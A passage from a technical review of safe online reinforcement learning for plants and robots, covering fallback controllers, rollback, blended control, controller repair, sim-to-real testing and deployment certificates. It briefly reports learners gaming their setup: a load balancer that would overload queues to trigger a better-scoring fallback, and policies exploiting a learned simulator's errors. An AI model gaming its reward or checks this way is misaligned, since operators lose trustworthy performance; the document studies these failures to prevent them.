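The tests took up 40% of all episodes. A simulated robot can fall over for 50 episodes without damage, but at the dosing plant, where episodes last an hour, a policy that went bad early in a training block could run for almost 50 hours before the program replaced it. Or's 2026 rule shortens the delay to a single trial update.

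### Letting a simpler controller take over

A fallback can act sooner, because it responds to the state of the plant and needs no statistics about the policy. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues call their fallback "training wheels" in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019). Their learner was a load balancer that decided which of ten simulated servers, running at different speeds, should answer each web request. It also chose a timeout, after which it sent a duplicate request to a second server. Duplicates speed up answers when the servers are quiet but add to congestion when they are busy.

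When the longest queue reached 100 requests, the fallback took over and sent each request to the shortest queue, without duplicates, until every queue was empty. The learner received an extra penalty for as long as the fallback ran. Without the penalty, a learner early in training would have learned to overload the queues to trigger the fallback, because the fallback earned better rewards than the learner's own near-random choices.

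Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible learner would ignore such takeovers. Learning from them makes sense here, because the load balancer's own decisions often make the queue too long.

Mao and colleagues changed the workload three times without warning, altering the mix of request sizes, doubling the rate of requests and shuffling the servers' speeds. Each time, the old policy soon pushed a queue past 100, the fallback drained it, and the learner adapted. The longest queue stayed below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds. The adapted policies then beat the best fixed rule by 9.8% on the first workload and 11.5% on the third.

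A learner without the fallback let its queues grow without limit within the first 1% of the experiment. This shows that an untrained controller needs protection. It is weaker evidence about a trained controller facing a change, because the comparison covers only the start of training.

#### Retraining after a takeover

Mao and colleagues' fallback returned control to the learner as soon as the queues were empty, whether or not the learner had improved. In the older Simplex design, which many later systems copy, the safe controller keeps control once it has taken over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues retrained the learned controller while the safe controller was in control, then handed control back to the learned one.

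In one test, Phan and colleagues simulated a rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback could stop the rover from its top speed of 0.8 metres a second within 0.2 metres. They added a required clearance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for blind spots between the sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore took over if the learned controller's next action would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It handed control back at 0.81 metres, and the gap between the two distances prevented rapid switching between the controllers.

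While the fallback drove, the learned controller ran in the background. At each step the software computed the action the learned controller would have taken, simulated the result one step ahead, and trained the controller on it. Any action that would have caused a takeover received a heavy penalty.

Takeovers happened in 456 of 10,000 runs and produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested four versions of the learned controller by itself, each from the same 1,000 starting points.

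| Updates since initial training | Runs with an action that called for a takeover | Runs that reached the target | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | −684 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on places where the controller had just failed. However, the average reward fell before it rose, so a retrained controller may not be better when it gets control back. Phan and colleagues' rule for returning control to the rover's controller checked only the distance to obstacles.

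They also tested a simulated insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained controller. The fallback, which stopped the insulin, took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. The improvement is large, but a badly undertrained controller is easy to improve. The paper also reports only 61 updates, which is puzzling because its method should produce at least one for every takeover.

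In a smaller experiment, Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum and replaced every dangerous action with a safe one. Some controllers learned from the safe substitute, while others learned from their own rejected action, with a penalty attached. In 1,000 test runs, the controllers trained on substitutes proposed a dangerous action every time, and the others never did. The result was the same with two learning algorithms. Training only on the substitute gives a controller no evidence that its own proposal was bad, so a log without the proposed actions would lack the data that mattered most in this experiment.

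#### Blending instead of switching

A hard switch can also disturb learning. While the safe controller is in charge, the executed action doesn't depend on the learned policy, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next takeover. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replaced the switch with a weighted average in a system named AutoSafe:

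executed action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The margin m is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge, so λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. The learner also adjusts p, which sets how late λ rises. Suppose the learned dose is 2 millilitres a minute, the safe dose is 6 and p is 5. At a margin of 0.5, λ is 0.08 and the plant gets 2.3 millilitres a minute. At a margin of 0.1, λ is 0.60 and the plant gets 4.4. Random exploration shrinks by the same factor, 1 − λ, so the controller experiments least near the edge of the safe region, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

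Cao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with switching on a simulated pole on a cart. The safe controller always steered the cart to the centre, but the task was to hold it at positions up to 0.2 metres away. With a hard switch, takeovers became rarer for about 20,000 steps and then levelled off. With blending, the learner kept reducing its reliance on the safe controller.

They also compared blending with switching on four simulated tasks. Neither method broke a safety limit on the cart or on a blood-sugar task, where switching earned slightly more reward. The harder tasks were a quadrotor and a four-legged robot. The table gives the average reward over five runs, with the average number of safety violations in brackets. A higher setting makes the safe controller take full control earlier.

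| Safety setting | Quadrotor, blending | Quadrotor, switching | Four-legged robot, blending | Four-legged robot, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 (1.0) | 143 (53.6) | 3,485 (1.0) | 1,559 (1.4) |
| 0.25 | 564 (0.2) | 14 (30.4) | 2,550 (0.6) | 2,073 (0.6) |
| 0.5 | 741 (0) | 18 (50.0) | 2,015 (0) | 1,881 (0.2) |
| 0.75 | 694 (0) | 23 (0) | 1,479 (0) | 1,970 (0) |

Blending clearly outperformed switching on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, the result depended on the setting, and switching did better at 0.75. Cao and colleagues report no violations on either task in their main results, but those results all use the 0.5 setting. Eliminating violations reduced the four-legged robot's reward by over 40%. Their description of the switching method also mentions no penalty to the learner for the dangerous actions it replaced. Phan and colleagues had already found that controllers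 learn poorly without such a penalty, so the comparison may overstate blending's advantage.

Cao and colleagues then ran AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole. A small onboard computer chose an action 50 times a second, while a separate workstation did the learning and periodically sent new parameters. In three runs, the learning controller improved and relied less and less on the safe controller, and they report that it interacted safely throughout. The test shows that the system works on hardware, but they describe no physical run with a hard switch or without protection, so we can't tell from it how much the blending contributed.

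### When the old checkpoint no longer fits

The robot and its task stayed the same in all of Dasagi and colleagues' experiments. If the plant changes, stored scores become misleading. Behdin and colleagues point out that friction is hard to model and that wear changes a robot's dynamics over time.

Suppose a motor swings a pendulum on a slowly rusting pivot (the scores here are invented). When the pivot was clean, the policy pushed gently and scored about 100. Friction has since grown, and the current policy has learned to push harder. It scores 80, while the gentle policy would now score 50. But the gentle policy's checkpoint is still stored with its old scores of about 100, so the current policy loses almost every paired comparison and the rollback rule restores the gentle policy.

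Worse, the rule can then repeatedly undo the learner's progress. After another 30 episodes of training, the policy may score 70 again, but this is still below the stored score of 100, so the program restores the gentle policy again. Re-testing the old checkpoint on the rusty pivot would reveal the error, but it would mean some episodes of poor control. Dasagi and colleagues suggest also using the same statistic to detect changes in the task.

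Freezing the policy would not help with the pendulum either. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, in *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (2022), measured how much worse a frozen policy can perform when conditions differ from those in training. They built on the training-wheels work, again with ten simulated servers and duplicate requests, but took the workloads from a day of records at a web company. They judged each policy by its tail latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish. A policy trained on one workload and then frozen had a tail latency 188% higher on a second workload, and 38% higher on a third, than policies trained for those workloads.

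Their remedy was to keep a separate policy, or expert, for each workload. A detector measured how often requests arrived and how large they were, and picked the expert accordingly. The system added a new expert to explore and learn when a new workload appeared, and reused the existing expert when an old workload returned. In effect, this is a rollback that chooses the snapshot by current conditions instead of by date.

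When workloads changed slowly, the experts clearly beat a single network, even one that received the detector's measurements as inputs. The single network forgot each workload while it trained on the next. When workloads changed a thousand times faster, it saw all of them during training and did as well as the experts. A detector that picked the wrong expert 10% of the time did not noticeably hurt performance. Hamadanian and colleagues also tried keeping old data instead of old policies. They organised the replay buffer in four ways, none of which did well under every schedule of changes.

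The experts still needed a fallback while they explored. It turned off duplicates once any queue passed 50 requests and returned control when all queues fell below 3. Without it, response times during exploration were up to ten times worse, and some learners never recovered. Once the queues were long enough, every request waited past the longest timeout and triggered a duplicate, which made the queues longer. Only turning off duplicates could drain them, and the queues grew faster than the learner could discover this.

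A waterworks could store expert policies for winter, the spring thaw and summer storms, because those conditions recur. A worn filter or a rusty pivot stays that way until somebody replaces it, so no stored policy suits it, and the controller has to keep learning or hand control to the fallback.

### Repairing the controller without going back

Repair tries to correct the fault without losing the sound learning that a rollback would discard. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) divided the possible starting conditions into regions and used a verifier to prove in which regions the controller succeeded. Their program then made random changes to the controller's parameters in search of improvements, with a barrier against losing those regions. It repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for a simulated underwater vehicle,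 but only 23.5% for a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

#### Adding a correction only if old successes survive

*Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes adding corrections to a controller without changing its original parameters. The experiments used two simulated humanoid robots, each performing two motions while being pushed. For each update, the program found a push that made the robot fail and searched for a correction that prevented the failure.

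The program then fitted a rule for when the correction could act, which had to exclude every state recorded during an earlier success. Finally, the program ran the combined controller from the start. It kept the correction only if the robot recovered without help and repeated every protected success movement for movement. Otherwise it kept the previous controller. At the dosing plant, the equivalent would be a muddy-water correction that cannot act in any situation recorded during successful clear-water dosing.

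Li and colleagues tested the controllers on 192 pushes that they had kept out of training. The original controllers survived 60. After two updates for each motion, the controllers survived 122, including those 60.

Li and colleagues also refitted the rules with the same corrections but without protecting the earlier successes. Survivals rose from 122 to 144, as the robots recovered from 33 pushes that the protected version had failed on but failed on 11 that it had survived. Of the 83 recorded successes, however, eight now ended in failure and another 38 followed a different path. An operator who cares only about total survivals would choose the unprotected version, but one who has to tell an inspector exactly which tested behaviour is unchanged would choose the protected version.

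The process was also less dependable than it appears from the totals. In two repeat runs for one motion, the program accepted the first update and skipped the second. It could work only on pushes that both the original and current controllers had failed to handle, so it could not fix an update that broke something the original controller could do. The main run on that motion also failed Li and colleagues' first acceptance standard, which allowed no new failures at any stage. They afterwards relaxed the standard to allow two, and set that limit before the repeat runs.

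#### Changing only the dangerous actions

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for repairing a controller after an attempt to prove it safe has failed. It works on controllers that divide the possible inputs into cells and take one fixed action in each. A verifier calculates a deliberate overestimate of the set of states the plant could reach. If any of those states is unsafe, ReachECO searches for a different action. The change may have to come several steps earlier, because a car that is already too close and too fast cannot avoid a crash by braking. The finished repair is a small patch that leaves the actions in all other cells unchanged.

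ReachECO made all five test controllers provably safe on a simulated cruise-control task, in which the controller must avoid hitting the car in front. The repair took about 19 seconds and changed the action in 12.6% of cells. When Kresse and colleagues also supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the repair took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of cells. Retraining the same kind of controller with that information took 25 seconds and changed 96.9% of cells. The repaired controllers' average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

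In another case, a simulated car made no unsafe move in 1,000 trial runs, but the verifier could not rule one out after three steps. The proof succeeded once ReachECO had changed 39 cells. The trial runs may have missed a rare danger, or the verifier's wide bounds may have included states that the car could never reach.

ReachECO needs a mathematical model of the plant and has so far been tried only on tasks with few variables. It also repairs a controller that has finished training. If the controller kept learning after the repair, the first update could invalidate the proof.

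#### What each response keeps

| Response | What the controller keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollback (Dasagi and colleagues) | Everything learned before the checkpoint | Everything learned since, sound or not |
| Fallback, retraining and hand-back (Phan and colleagues) | Most of its learning, with corrections where it failed | Performance while the fallback runs |
| One expert per condition (Hamadanian and colleagues) | A policy for every condition met so far | Lessons that one condition could have taught another |
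| Protected additions (Li and colleagues) | Identical behaviour in recorded successes | Recoveries that the protection blocks |
| Cell-by-cell repair (Kresse and colleagues) | The same action in every unrepaired cell | Further learning, unless someone repeats the proof |

Rollback requires the least from the operator, who needs a good snapshot but no diagnosis or model. Both 2026 repair methods need a simulator or model for trying changes. Li and colleagues' test also requires the robot to repeat a run exactly, which is never possible on a river.

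### What the comparisons isolate

Dasagi and colleagues come closest to isolating the benefit of rollback, because their two versions used the same learning algorithm, settings and tasks. The only other difference was that the version with rollback paused for tests. On the pole-balancing task, they varied the rollback threshold from 0 upwards. A threshold of 0 never triggers a rollback, so the low end of that range approximates the missing control, a learner that pauses for tests but never rolls back.

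The two server experiments test fallback, and both show a large benefit during exploration. Phan and colleagues measured retraining after a takeover but did not compare handing control back with leaving the fallback in charge. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kresse and colleagues included a version that only restored an older controller, so their figures cannot show that repair works better than rollback.

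Only Cao and colleagues' cart-and-pole experiment was run outside simulation. Hamadanian and colleagues used workloads from real records but simulated the servers. In simulation, resets are easy and repeated failures do no damage, which favours methods that depend on them.

The experiments tested bad settings, new workloads, pushes and undertrained controllers. None gave the learner a faulty sensor, although rollback should help most in that case. The Drayton Valley pilot would suit such a test because it discards its water. Researchers could run the same learner unprotected, with rollback, with a fallback and with both, and feed each version a week of false turbidity readings before correcting the sensor. They could then repeat the test with a lasting change to the plant, such as a pump that delivers 10% more. Rollback should help the learner recover from the false readings but do harm after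 the lasting change.

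## Comparing learning in the real world with learning in simulation

Most of the experiments with rollback, fallback and repair ran in simulation, but an operator needs to know whether the same learner would do as well on a real plant. Engineers can run a frozen policy many times in both settings and compare the average scores. They can't do this with a controller that keeps learning, because every run produces a different policy and they get only one run on the plant.

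### How small differences grow

Suppose two identical plants have identical dosing controllers. Each controller tracks the average reward it has received for a low dose and for a high dose, and uses the dose with the better average. In the long run, the low dose averages a reward of −4 and the high dose −5. Each controller first tries both doses once. At the first plant, a few minutes of muddy water arrive during the low dose, which scores −6, so the controller settles on the high dose. At the second plant, the low dose scores −3, so the controller settles on the low dose. The first controller never tries the low dose again, so it never collects the data that would correct its mistake. After a day, the two logs have almost no actions in common.

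The same mud would have lowered a frozen policy's score by a few points, with no lasting effect. Exploration gives a learner a chance to recover, but it is random and adds differences of its own. A small error in a simulator can have the same effect as the mud and make the simulated learner develop differently from the real one. Even in a perfect simulator, two runs can diverge widely by chance.

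In simulation, engineers can measure how much chance affects a result by restarting from the same state with new random numbers, but they cannot do this in a real plant. In the formalism Behdin and colleagues use to describe deployment, the next observation depends on the whole history of actions and observations, so a controller can never return to a situation it has already passed through. Restoring a snapshot resets the controller but not the plant, and Luo and colleagues add that resetting a physical system may require a person.

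In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) require that two ways of learning be compared from the same retained state and the same experience, with the same budget. A simulator can meet that condition exactly, but at the dosing plant the second learner to run would start with a filter that the first had already used.

### Three comparisons

Engineers can compare a plant with its simulator in three ways, and each leaves something open.

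| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen snapshot, run in both settings | Whether the simulator scores this policy correctly | Situations the policy never reaches, and how a learner would change |
| Logged inputs and actions, replayed through the simulator | Where and how fast the simulator departs from the record | The effect of actions nobody took |
| Learning resumed from one snapshot in both settings | Whether the two learners end up performing alike | Whether a difference comes from the simulator or from luck |

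The engineer turns learning off and runs the same frozen snapshot of the policy in the simulator and at the plant. Because the policy stays the same, every hour at the plant adds evidence about it. If it averages −4 in the simulator and −9 at the plant, the simulator is wrong about something that matters to this policy. Behdin and colleagues list sensor sampling rates, noise, and the delay between sensing and acting among the likely causes. But a policy that doses generously never produces cloudy water, so the test would miss an error in how the simulator treats cloudy water. A learner that starts from the same snapshot may produce cloudy water within a week.

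To check the simulator against a log, the engineer starts it from a logged state, feeds it the actions the plant carried out, and compares its readings with the recorded ones. Suppose the simulator overestimates turbidity by 0.001 at each one-minute step, and 99% of any error carries over to the next step. If the engineer resets the simulator to the recorded reading every minute, the error stays at 0.001, too small to notice. If the simulator runs on from its own predictions, the error reaches 0.045 after an hour and levels off at 0.1, a third of Liu's first turbidity threshold. A learner in the simulator would experience this accumulated error.

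A simulator can match the log well and still be wrong about what an action does. If the dose stayed at 4 millilitres a minute throughout the month-long log, a simulator in which the dose has no effect on turbidity could match the log as well as a correct one. A learner inside that simulator would soon stop dosing, because using coagulant would lower its score and have no benefit.

Resuming learning in both the plant and the simulator comes closest to what the operator wants to know. Both learners need the full snapshot, not only the parameters. The result is hard to interpret because either a simulator error or chance can grow into a large difference between them. The engineer can learn more by freezing both controllers after a week and running each in both settings. If each does well only where it trained, the simulator and the plant reward different behaviour. If both do equally well in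 both settings, the gap between their learning curves was probably due to chance.

Even close agreement between simulated and real behavior would not prove that the simulator reproduces the causes of the real behavior. For example, the simulated X-15 drifted and spun much as the real one had, but probably because of a different fault.

### One real run against twenty simulated ones

Suppose an engineer resumes learning from one snapshot 20 times in the simulator. The final scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The plant's only run scores 75. If the simulator is right and the scores are roughly normal, a new run should fall within this range 95% of the time:

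100 ± 2.093 × 15 × √(1 + 1/20) = 100 ± 32.2

The range is about 68 to 132. The 1 under the root accounts for random variation in the new run, and the 1/20 accounts for uncertainty in the simulated average. The 2.093 is the multiplier for a 95% range when the standard deviation is estimated from 20 runs. A score of 75 lies inside the range, so it does not show that the simulator is wrong.

A single run is also poor evidence that the simulator is right. If runs at the plant averaged 75, with the same spread, a single run would fall below 68 only about 32% of the time, so the test would miss this 25-point error about two times in three.

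Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would narrow the range only to 71–129, because the result of the one real run still depends on chance. A second real run helps much more. The average of two real runs should lie between 77 and 123, so an average of 75 would be evidence against the simulator. For five real runs, the range is 84 to 116.

The operator can't repeat the same month at the plant, but could restore the snapshot and run the learner again the next month, or use a similar plant elsewhere. Differences in season and equipment would then widen the spread of results. Splitting the single run into 700 hourly scores can't replace these extra runs, because the same chance events early in the run influence all 700 hours. The hourly scores therefore show how much one learner varies from hour to hour, not how much learners differ from each other.

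The simulated runs also need to vary in everything that could have gone differently at the plant. If all 20 use the same recorded river data, the standard deviation of 15 reflects only the learner's random choices, and the range is too narrow.

### Drones that adapted in flight

Learning in the real world can produce different results from learning in simulation even when the physics match, because the data differ. El Mabsout and colleagues could command any manoeuvre in simulation as often as they liked. With a real drone they had to begin gently, mostly with commands below 50 degrees per second, and the controller forgot how to handle commands above 100 degrees per second.

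They trace the forgetting to the reward, which combined accurate flying with low power use. A hovering drone is already on target, so the accuracy part of the reward stays near its maximum and only the power part varies. On such data, the best policy appears to be not to control the motors at all. Liu's dosing controller learned a similar policy in winter, when the water was clean.

El Mabsout and colleagues reproduced the forgetting with a simulated arm that reached for targets. The physics stayed the same, but the new targets all lay within 0.1 metres instead of 0.2. Ordinary retraining on these nearer targets made the arm unstable on the full set. Narrower data can therefore cause forgetting even if the simulator is perfect.

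Their remedy uses two critics, which are networks that estimate Q-values. One, the anchor critic, comes from simulation and keeps training on stored simulated data. The other learns from flight. The policy then maximises the average of

Q_flight × (Q_anchor)ʷ

with both values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight w sets how firmly the policy holds to its old behaviour. With w = 1, a policy that scores 0.95 in flight and 0.3 on the simulated data gets 0.285, while one that scores 0.8 on both gets 0.64. The product makes it unprofitable to give up hard turns for slightly better hovering.

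After 15 updates in free flight, the average current fell 47%, from 13.7 to 7.24 amps, and the motor commands became smoother. The average tracking error rose from 12.55 to 14.13, so the drone flew no more accurately, although accuracy was one of the main goals. These figures compare the drone before and after adaptation, so they can't show how much of the saving came from the anchor. El Mabsout and colleagues also warn that if the simulator is far from reality, anchoring could produce a policy that suits neither the simulator nor the real world.

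### Failure-Aware RL on a physical arm

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, tested one protective measure in simulation and in the real world. A learned model predicts whether the next few actions will cause a failure that requires a person to intervene, such as a ball rolling out of reach or a fragile object hitting a wall. If it predicts a failure, a recovery policy acts in place of the main policy. The researchers trained the model and the recovery policy beforehand and froze both while the main policy learned. For each physical task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the robot arm by remote control to supply examples of success, failure and recovery.

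Failures fell by an average of 43.6% in simulation and 73.1% on the physical arm, compared with an unprotected learner. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the protection works better in reality. The的 simulated figure is based on the number of episodes that contained a failure, and the physical figure on the number of individual failing steps. The simulation covered four tasks of a million steps each, while the physical trials covered three tasks of 50 episodes each. An arm that pressed an object against a wall for ten steps could count once by the first method and ten times by the second.

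The average rewards on the physical arm are less favourable to the protected learner than the failure counts.

| Physical task | Unprotected learner, before and after | Protected learner, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a fragile object to a spot behind a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Pushing an object past a moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Kicking a ball without losing it | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

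Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.3% for the protected learner, but the same calculation gives 15.0% for the unprotected one. The protected learner finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but it had started ahead on all three. The starting scores had standard deviations of 121 to 150, so chance could explain the differences in reward. The hardware experiment supports the claim of fewer failures much better than any claim of faster learning.

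### Learning inside a learned simulator

When nobody can write down the physics, engineers can train a simulator on recorded data. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm play with bowls, blocks and a towel for 30 hours, sometimes unsupervised for up to eight hours at a stretch. They then trained a video model to predict the next camera images from recent ones and the robot's next movements. A policy can act inside the generated video as it would on the robot.

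They first replayed recorded actions through the play model, using more than 500 clips of successes and failures. They also trained another model on demonstrations by people. With six hours of data each, the two models predicted successful movements about equally well. On missed grasps, the demonstration model's prediction error, measured as visual difference, was 0.080, against 0.066 for the play model. Its most common fault was to predict a success where the real robot had failed, because people's demonstrations contain few failures. The log of a well-run waterworks also contains few failures, so a simulator fitted to it has little data on cloudy water and may predict clear water after a dose that is far too low.

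Yin and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning entirely inside the model, starting from policies trained on ten or fewer demonstrations. Real success rates rose by up to 65%. With longer training, though, the policy could keep improving inside the model while its real success rate fell, because the model wrongly classified some near misses as successes and the policy came to specialise in them. Yin and colleagues recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training, or keeping the policy close to the original.

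Yin and colleagues also found that some policies learned nonsensical actions that scored well only in a faulty model, yet still did well on the robot. They suggest this happened because the imagined situations behind those actions never arose in reality. A policy that exploits a simulator's errors is therefore suspect, but only a real-world test can show whether it is bad.

Snapshots are therefore useful during simulated training too. An engineer who keeps one every few hundred updates and tests several on the real system can put an earlier version into service if it performs better than the final one. These tests need enough trials to show a difference. Yin and colleagues gave each checkpoint 20 trials, which at a success rate of 50% leaves a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, so only a steep decline would be detectable.

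### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Yin and colleagues also measured how well their model predicted the success of 18 fixed policies, testing each in 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With only 18 policies, the 95% interval is about 0.69 to 0.95.

A high correlation means that policies with better simulated scores tend to have better real ones. The simulated scores can still be wrong, because adding 20 points to every one would leave the correlation unchanged. Correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Yin and colleagues chose policies with a wide range of success rates, while successive versions of a learning controller are often nearly alike. If the versions' true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each version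 gets 20 real and 50 simulated trials, chance alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.24 even for a perfect simulator. A simulator that can distinguish good policies from bad ones may therefore be no help in deciding whether a single update did harm.

#### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Engineers can also use real trials to correct the simulator's bias. In the method of Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, the robot attempts a small number of set-ups both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. One version of the estimate is

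real success rate ≈ average of the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulations. In 50 paired set-ups, it succeeds 31 times in reality and 39 times in simulation. The correction is 0.62 − 0.78 = −0.16, so the estimated real-world success rate is 64%.

The number of real trials saved depends on how often the real and simulated outcomes in each pair agree. If they differ in 10 of the 50 pairs, the differences have a variance of 0.174, compared with 0.236 for the real outcomes alone, so the engineer needs about 26% fewer real trials for the same precision. If they differ in 16 pairs, the variance rises to 0.294, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator. Badithela and colleagues saved 20 to 25% of hardware trials in their experiments, but they also describe a case where the simulator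 was too inaccurate to help.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine this correction with bounds that stay valid no matter when the engineer stops testing. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to simulated scenes that a program reconstructs from real ones.

All three methods estimate the performance of a fixed policy. If the controller keeps learning, pairs collected on Monday apply to Monday's policy, and the simulator's bias may be different for Friday's. An engineer could instead pair whole learning runs, with one real run and one simulated run from each starting snapshot. But if the plant provides only one real run, there is only one pair, which is too few to estimate a variance.

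### A waterworks with no simulator

The Drayton Valley pilot has no simulator, and its data suggest that one would be hard to build. Besides the muddy spring thaw, Janjua and colleagues describe further surges in early summer, when mountain snow melts and heavy rain falls. Readings change when operators clean a sensor or fit a new membrane, and they disappear while the plant is down for maintenance. Backwashing, which cleans the filter by sending water backwards through it, changes the normal range of many sensors for a few minutes several times a day. A simulator would also have to model both the effect of a dose change on filter pressure, which appears within half an hour, and the wear that overdosing can cause over months.

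Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, had a more modest aim. They used over two years of logs from the same pilot to fit calibration models, an idea from *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022). A calibration model imitates the plant well enough to be useful for choosing the learner's settings, such as its step size, before the learner goes into service. The model's scores for the settings can be wrong as long as they rank the settings correctly.

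Coblin and colleagues' best models use logged data instead of equations for water. To predict the next second, the program finds the three most similar moments in the log and uses what followed them. Because every prediction comes from something the plant once did, the models cannot produce impossible readings, but they also cannot predict a flood worse than any in the log. The team built five such models, each leaving out a different fifth of the data, and judged each setting by its worst rank among the five.

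Coblin and colleagues dropped sensors with constant or persistently missing values, which left 142 of the 480 inputs. They ran each model for 30,000 steps, just over eight hours of plant time, and compared its readings with the recorded ones. The nearest-moment models produced realistic filter pressure but did less well on other sensors. Two neural networks trained to predict the next second tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps, or less than two minutes. Unlike the neural networks, the nearest-moment models also gave roughly the same ranking of step sizes as the real data.

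Coblin and colleagues could check those rankings because their learner only made predictions. A prediction doesn't change the river, so the researchers could replay the same recorded days to one learner after another and get a true answer each time. This is the only case in which a plant's history can be repeated, because a learner that sets the dose would change the readings that follow, and the recording would no longer apply.

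The models did worse when conditions changed. Coblin and colleagues trained a predictor on six months of data, built a calibration model from another six, and tried to use that model to choose the step size for further learning in April, May and July 2023. On the real data, very small steps worked well in April, soon after the training period, but worse in later months, when the predictor needed to adapt more. In the calibration model, much the same step sizes worked best whatever the month. Starting it from moments that resembled the target month made little difference. Using a full year of log data instead of a week gave a closer match for water temperature but a poorer one for turbidity.

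A calibration model could help rule out a very poor step size for the dosing controller before installation, but it could not show how well the learner would adapt to conditions next spring or what would happen at a dose no operator had tried.

### What a certificate covers after the next update

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal test for deciding whether a trained policy may go into service. The operator first writes a "deployment contract" that states the conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable chance of failure, and the fallback controller. In the paper's experiments, 70% of the conditions were ordinary and 30% were stressful, with disturbances such as sensor noise, delay and drift. The acceptable chance of failure was 5%.

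The program runs the policy in simulation, focusing on conditions near the border between success and failure, and a neural network uses the results to predict a risk p. The program calculates a safety margin q by comparing the network's predictions for 500 other policies with how those policies performed under the contract. It approves the policy if p + q is at most 0.05 and rejects it if p alone is above 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and the fallback stays in control. For example, if q is 0.02, the program approves a policy with a predicted risk of 0.02, abstains on one at 0.04, and rejects one at 0.07.

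Jang, Baek and colleagues prove that the chance of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. This limit applies to all policies, so if the program approved half of them, up to 20% of the approved ones could be unsafe. In tests on two simulated plants, a paper mill and a standard chemical-process benchmark, only 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The program reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies.

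The certificate is only as reliable as the simulator and the contract. The share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2% when real conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Recalibrating as conditions changed reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

Updating the policy causes a separate problem, even if conditions stay the same. The proof assumes that the new policy is a random draw from the same pool as the 500 calibration policies, which were trained separately using 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. An updated dosing controller is instead produced by training one approved policy further on one plant's data. Jang and colleagues list non-stationary training among the violations of their assumption. Strictly, the certificate stops applying at the first update. One small update will rarely change the risk much, but the certificate doesn't limit how much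 the risk can change over a day of 86,400 updates.

The operator could certify each new version. The search for the border takes about 152 simulated runs per policy, which is practical for a controller that retrains daily. But if 365 versions passed in a year and 4.4% of the approvals were wrong, the plant would run an unsafe version on about 16 days. Those days would probably come in streaks, because consecutive versions are similar and a flaw missed in one is likely to be missed in the next.

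Another approach is to certify the learner instead of its latest policy. An engineer could simulate 500 separate months of learning and count how many ever produced an unsafe controller. The count would directly measure the learner's safety on the simulated plant. The engineer could then check the result against one month of learning on the real plant, but that is as weak a test as the single score of 75.

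A certificate stays useful longest when it is issued for a specific snapshot. The certified version can run the plant while a copy learns in the background, and the copy takes over only after passing the same test. If the copy later gets worse, the operator can restore a version that has already passed. Storing the contract and the simulator version with each snapshot lets the operator check whether the certificate still applies to the plant before restoring that snapshot.

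## Learning controllers in commercial service

A certificate for one snapshot is of little use to a company whose live policy changes several times a day. A few companies use such policies to serve paying customers or control working equipment. Most of the performance figures come from the companies themselves, but their accounts show how often the policies change and what happened when some went wrong. Some products sold as reinforcement learning do not appear to learn in service.

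| System | What it decides | Does data from service change the live policy? | Time between live versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft's matching | Which driver gets which rider | Yes | About 4 seconds |
| Cursor Tab | Which code edits to suggest | Yes | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor's Composer | How to write and edit code on request | Yes | About 5 hours |
| RLCore's RLTune | Chemical doses, pumping and aeration | Yes, by the company's account | Continuous, by the company's account |
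| Yokogawa's AI control | Valve positions in chemical plants | Apparently not | One version stayed in use for about a year |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | What to reply to users | Only through released updates | Two to three months on average |

### Lyft's driver matching

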